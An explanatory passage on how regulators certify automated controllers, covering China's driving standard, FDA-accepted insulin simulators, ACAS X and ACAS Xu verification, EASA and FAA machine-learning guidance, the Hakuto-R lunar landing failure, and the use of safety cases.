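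China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires simulation, closed-site and road tests, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It covers vehicles at Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system needs no driver in the conditions it is designed for. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) describes the standard as aligned with the global regulation but with standardised test scenarios added.

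An approved operating domain can be narrow. Under China's first Level 3 permits, from December 2025, one car model may drive itself only in a single lane, in congestion, at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain expressways in Chongqing.

### Simulated patients instead of animals

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin controllers. These controllers read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the flow from an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and too little lets glucose rise dangerously.

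*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Each patient is a set of equations for how meals and insulin change blood glucose, with parameters chosen to cover the variation among real people with type 1 diabetes. Separate models simulate the errors of particular glucose sensors and the behaviour of particular pumps. The team validated the simulator against clinical data, including glucose changes after meals and the effect of a unit of insulin.

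This approval made sense partly because animal testing was a weak alternative. Simulated patients can represent the differences between a small child and an adult, which a few dogs can't. But if all 300 virtual patients stay safe, that shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in the simulated population is below about 1%. The FDA also accepted simulation only as a replacement for animal testing, and each controller still had to go through trials in people.

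In a trial reported by Kovatchev and colleagues in 2010, 20 adults each spent about 14 hours under an insulin controller developed entirely in simulation. The patients had five episodes of low glucose during the night, compared with 23 under their usual pump treatment. A later controller from the University of Virginia group became the commercial system Control-IQ. In a six-month trial with 168 patients, published by Brown and colleagues in 2019, time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and stayed at 59% without it. Data from more than 9,000 users in their first year showed a similar gain of about ten percentage points.

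The developers also had to correct the simulator. A 2013 version changed how insulin acts when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The original was therefore least complete at low glucose levels, where a controller's mistakes are most dangerous. A 2018 paper by Visentin and colleagues extended the model from a single meal to a single day by letting a patient's response to insulin vary with the time of day. These revisions came as trials supplied more data. Developers of a drone simulator also get more data once the drone is in service.

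Other failures could not have shown up in a simulator of glucose and insulin, however accurate its virtual patients were. In 2024 the FDA announced the most serious class of recall for a phone app that works with the Control-IQ pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and its constant communication with the pump drained the pump's battery, which could stop insulin delivery. The FDA had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths.

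Learned controllers have begun to take the same route to approval. In 2024 Kovatchev and colleagues tested a neural network that imitates one of their conventional controllers, which uses a model of the patient to plan ahead. Fifteen people used both, and time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original. The trial supports the claim that the two perform similarly on average, but is far too small to rule out rare dangerous doses.

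### A collision-avoidance system computed by planning

ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Of all certified equipment, it comes closest to using the planning theory above. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its design, which models an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. In the version for airliners, the state includes the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally, and the current advice. The model assigns a high penalty to a near collision and a low one to an unnecessary alert or a change of advice.

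A computer divides these variables into a grid and solves the MDP by dynamic programming. This produces a table of the expected cost of each instruction in each state. In flight, the equipment estimates the current state, interpolates in the table and gives the instruction with the lowest expected cost.

The table is optimal for the model on the grid, but the developers did not ask regulators to accept that as proof of safety. They tested the table in a different, more detailed simulator that included sensor errors and delayed pilot reactions. This second simulator could expose cases where the planner's choices relied on errors in its own model. The simulated encounters came from a statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US air traffic. The team also replayed encounters recorded in service to measure how often the system would disturb pilots unnecessarily.

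International aviation standards express the requirement as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = expected collisions with the system / expected collisions without it

An aircraft collision avoidance system's risk ratio is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. On a standard set of simulated encounters, this ratio must be at most 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system, 0.32 if it has one but doesn't respond to it, and 0.04 if it has one and responds. Developers can measure the ratio much more precisely in simulation than in flight because collisions are extremely rare. But the ratio depends on the encounter model, which is built from radar recordings, so it doesn't account for kinds of encounters missing from those recordings.

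Flight tests of ACAS X began in 2013, and the industry standard for the airliner version followed in 2018. The system has far less service experience than its predecessor, TCAS II, which airliners have carried since the 1990s. TCAS II's record shows that flaws can remain hidden after large simulation campaigns. In some real encounters, version 7 could fail to reverse its advice when the other aircraft moved the same way, and version 7.1 corrected the logic.

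Formal analysis found problems in ACAS X before it entered service. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved which instructions are safe under stated assumptions about how both aircraft fly. They compared an early version of the ACAS X table with those results and found states where its advice conflicted with the theorem. Some conflicts with a worst-case standard are expected because dynamic programming minimises an average cost, but engineers need to know where they occur.

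### Replacing the table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, had a table of more than two gigabytes. In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed compressing it into neural networks that took about three megabytes. The networks learned to approximate the table's values, so even if the table was optimal for its model, the networks were not guaranteed to be.

Researchers then used these networks to develop verification methods. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each. They proved several properties, such as that a network never advises a turn in certain situations where none is needed, and found counterexamples to others.

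Most of this research checked one instruction at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They found some that ended in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with instructions and an intruder flying in a straight line, which all make collisions easier to avoid. The result applies to networks made from an early prototype, and the approved standard for ACAS Xu kept the tables. For learned controllers in general, it shows that correct individual instructions don't guarantee a safe sequence of actions.

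### Guidance on machine learning in aviation

Aviation authorities are now writing rules for equipment that contains neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper describes "learning assurance", which covers defining the operational design domain, collecting data that represent it, training and testing the network, and transferring the finished network to the aircraft's computer. EASA also asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning limits on how much worse a network may do on new data than on the data used to develop it.

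Like the drone's certificate, these bounds don't cover distribution shift. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but defers reinforcement learning, so it doesn't yet provide a complete route to certification for a controller trained by trial and error in a simulator. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning much of the guidance into formal specifications.

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes systems that have finished learning from systems that keep learning in service. A single certificate can cover only a system that has finished learning. One that keeps learning would need something like Dejavu's lifetime error budget.

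For small drones, the FAA has used a much more direct test. Before certifying Matternet's M2 delivery drone in 2022, it required a series of real flights without a failure that led to loss of control, loss of flight or an emergency landing outside the planned area. The report had to include every flight a drone made once it had begun the tests, which stops a manufacturer from discarding bad results. The test closely resembles the zero-failure test for the landing controller, but simulated flights can't replace the real ones.

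### When the simulations left out the terrain

A landing failure shows why regulators ask about a simulator's scope as well as its accuracy. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. The lander passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres, and its measured altitude suddenly rose. The software rejected altitude readings too far from its own estimate, so it treated the correct reading as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

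In its report a month later, ispace said it had changed the landing site after completing a major design review. Its many landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The controller was conventional software, not a neural network, and the simulated physics may have been excellent. A rule that requires engineers to state a simulator's scope, and to recheck it when the planned use changes, directly addresses this kind of error.

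### A bound, a list of scenarios or a safety case?

| Regime | Main demand | Numerical requirement | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Safety case | No common failure rate | One of three kinds of test |
| EU 2022/1426 | Audit, scenarios and tests | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Allowed if credible |
| China's 2026 standard | Standardised scenarios and safety documents | Varies with the test | One of three kinds of test |
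| FDA, insulin controllers | Simulation, then human trials | Set for each trial | Replaces animal trials |
| Collision avoidance | Risk ratio on standard encounters | 0.18, 0.32 or 0.04 | Main source of the ratio |
| EASA, machine learning | Assurance of the learning process | Bounds proposed by the applicant | Supporting evidence |
| FAA, small delivery drones | Real flights without a serious failure | Fixed amount of flying | Cannot replace the flights |

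The risk ratio is the clearest case of a regulator setting a numerical target that developers can meet in simulation. It works because aviation authorities agreed in advance which encounters to simulate and had decades of radar data to base them on. No comparable standard set of landings exists for drones that land in private gardens.

Scenario lists are easier to inspect, but passing every scenario once reveals little about a controller's failure rate. A controller that crashes in 0.5% of runs, five times the operator's limit, has a 37% chance of passing all 200 scenarios if each is run once. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, argues in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that Regulation 185 accepts scenario coverage as evidence but not miles driven. Miles on easy roads are poor evidence about difficult ones, but coverage can't replace a measured failure rate because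 it doesn't show how often each scenario occurs or how reliably the vehicle handles it.

A safety case can combine both kinds of evidence with an argument for the assumptions that connect them, but its quality depends on the people who write and review it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The aircraft's safety case had existed for more than a year. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that it left about 40% of the hazards open, and he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Requiring a safety case is therefore useful only if an independent assessor has the time, skill and authority to reject it.

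US road regulators may also move towards safety cases. In October 2026, NHTSA listed safety cases and advanced testing methods as possible chapters for its updated voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

None of these regimes relies on a planning guarantee. An applicant could include a near-optimality theorem in a safety case, but the assessor would still ask how often the finished system fails. Even for ACAS X, where a planner computed the whole policy, the case for approval came from testing that policy on encounters the planner had not used.
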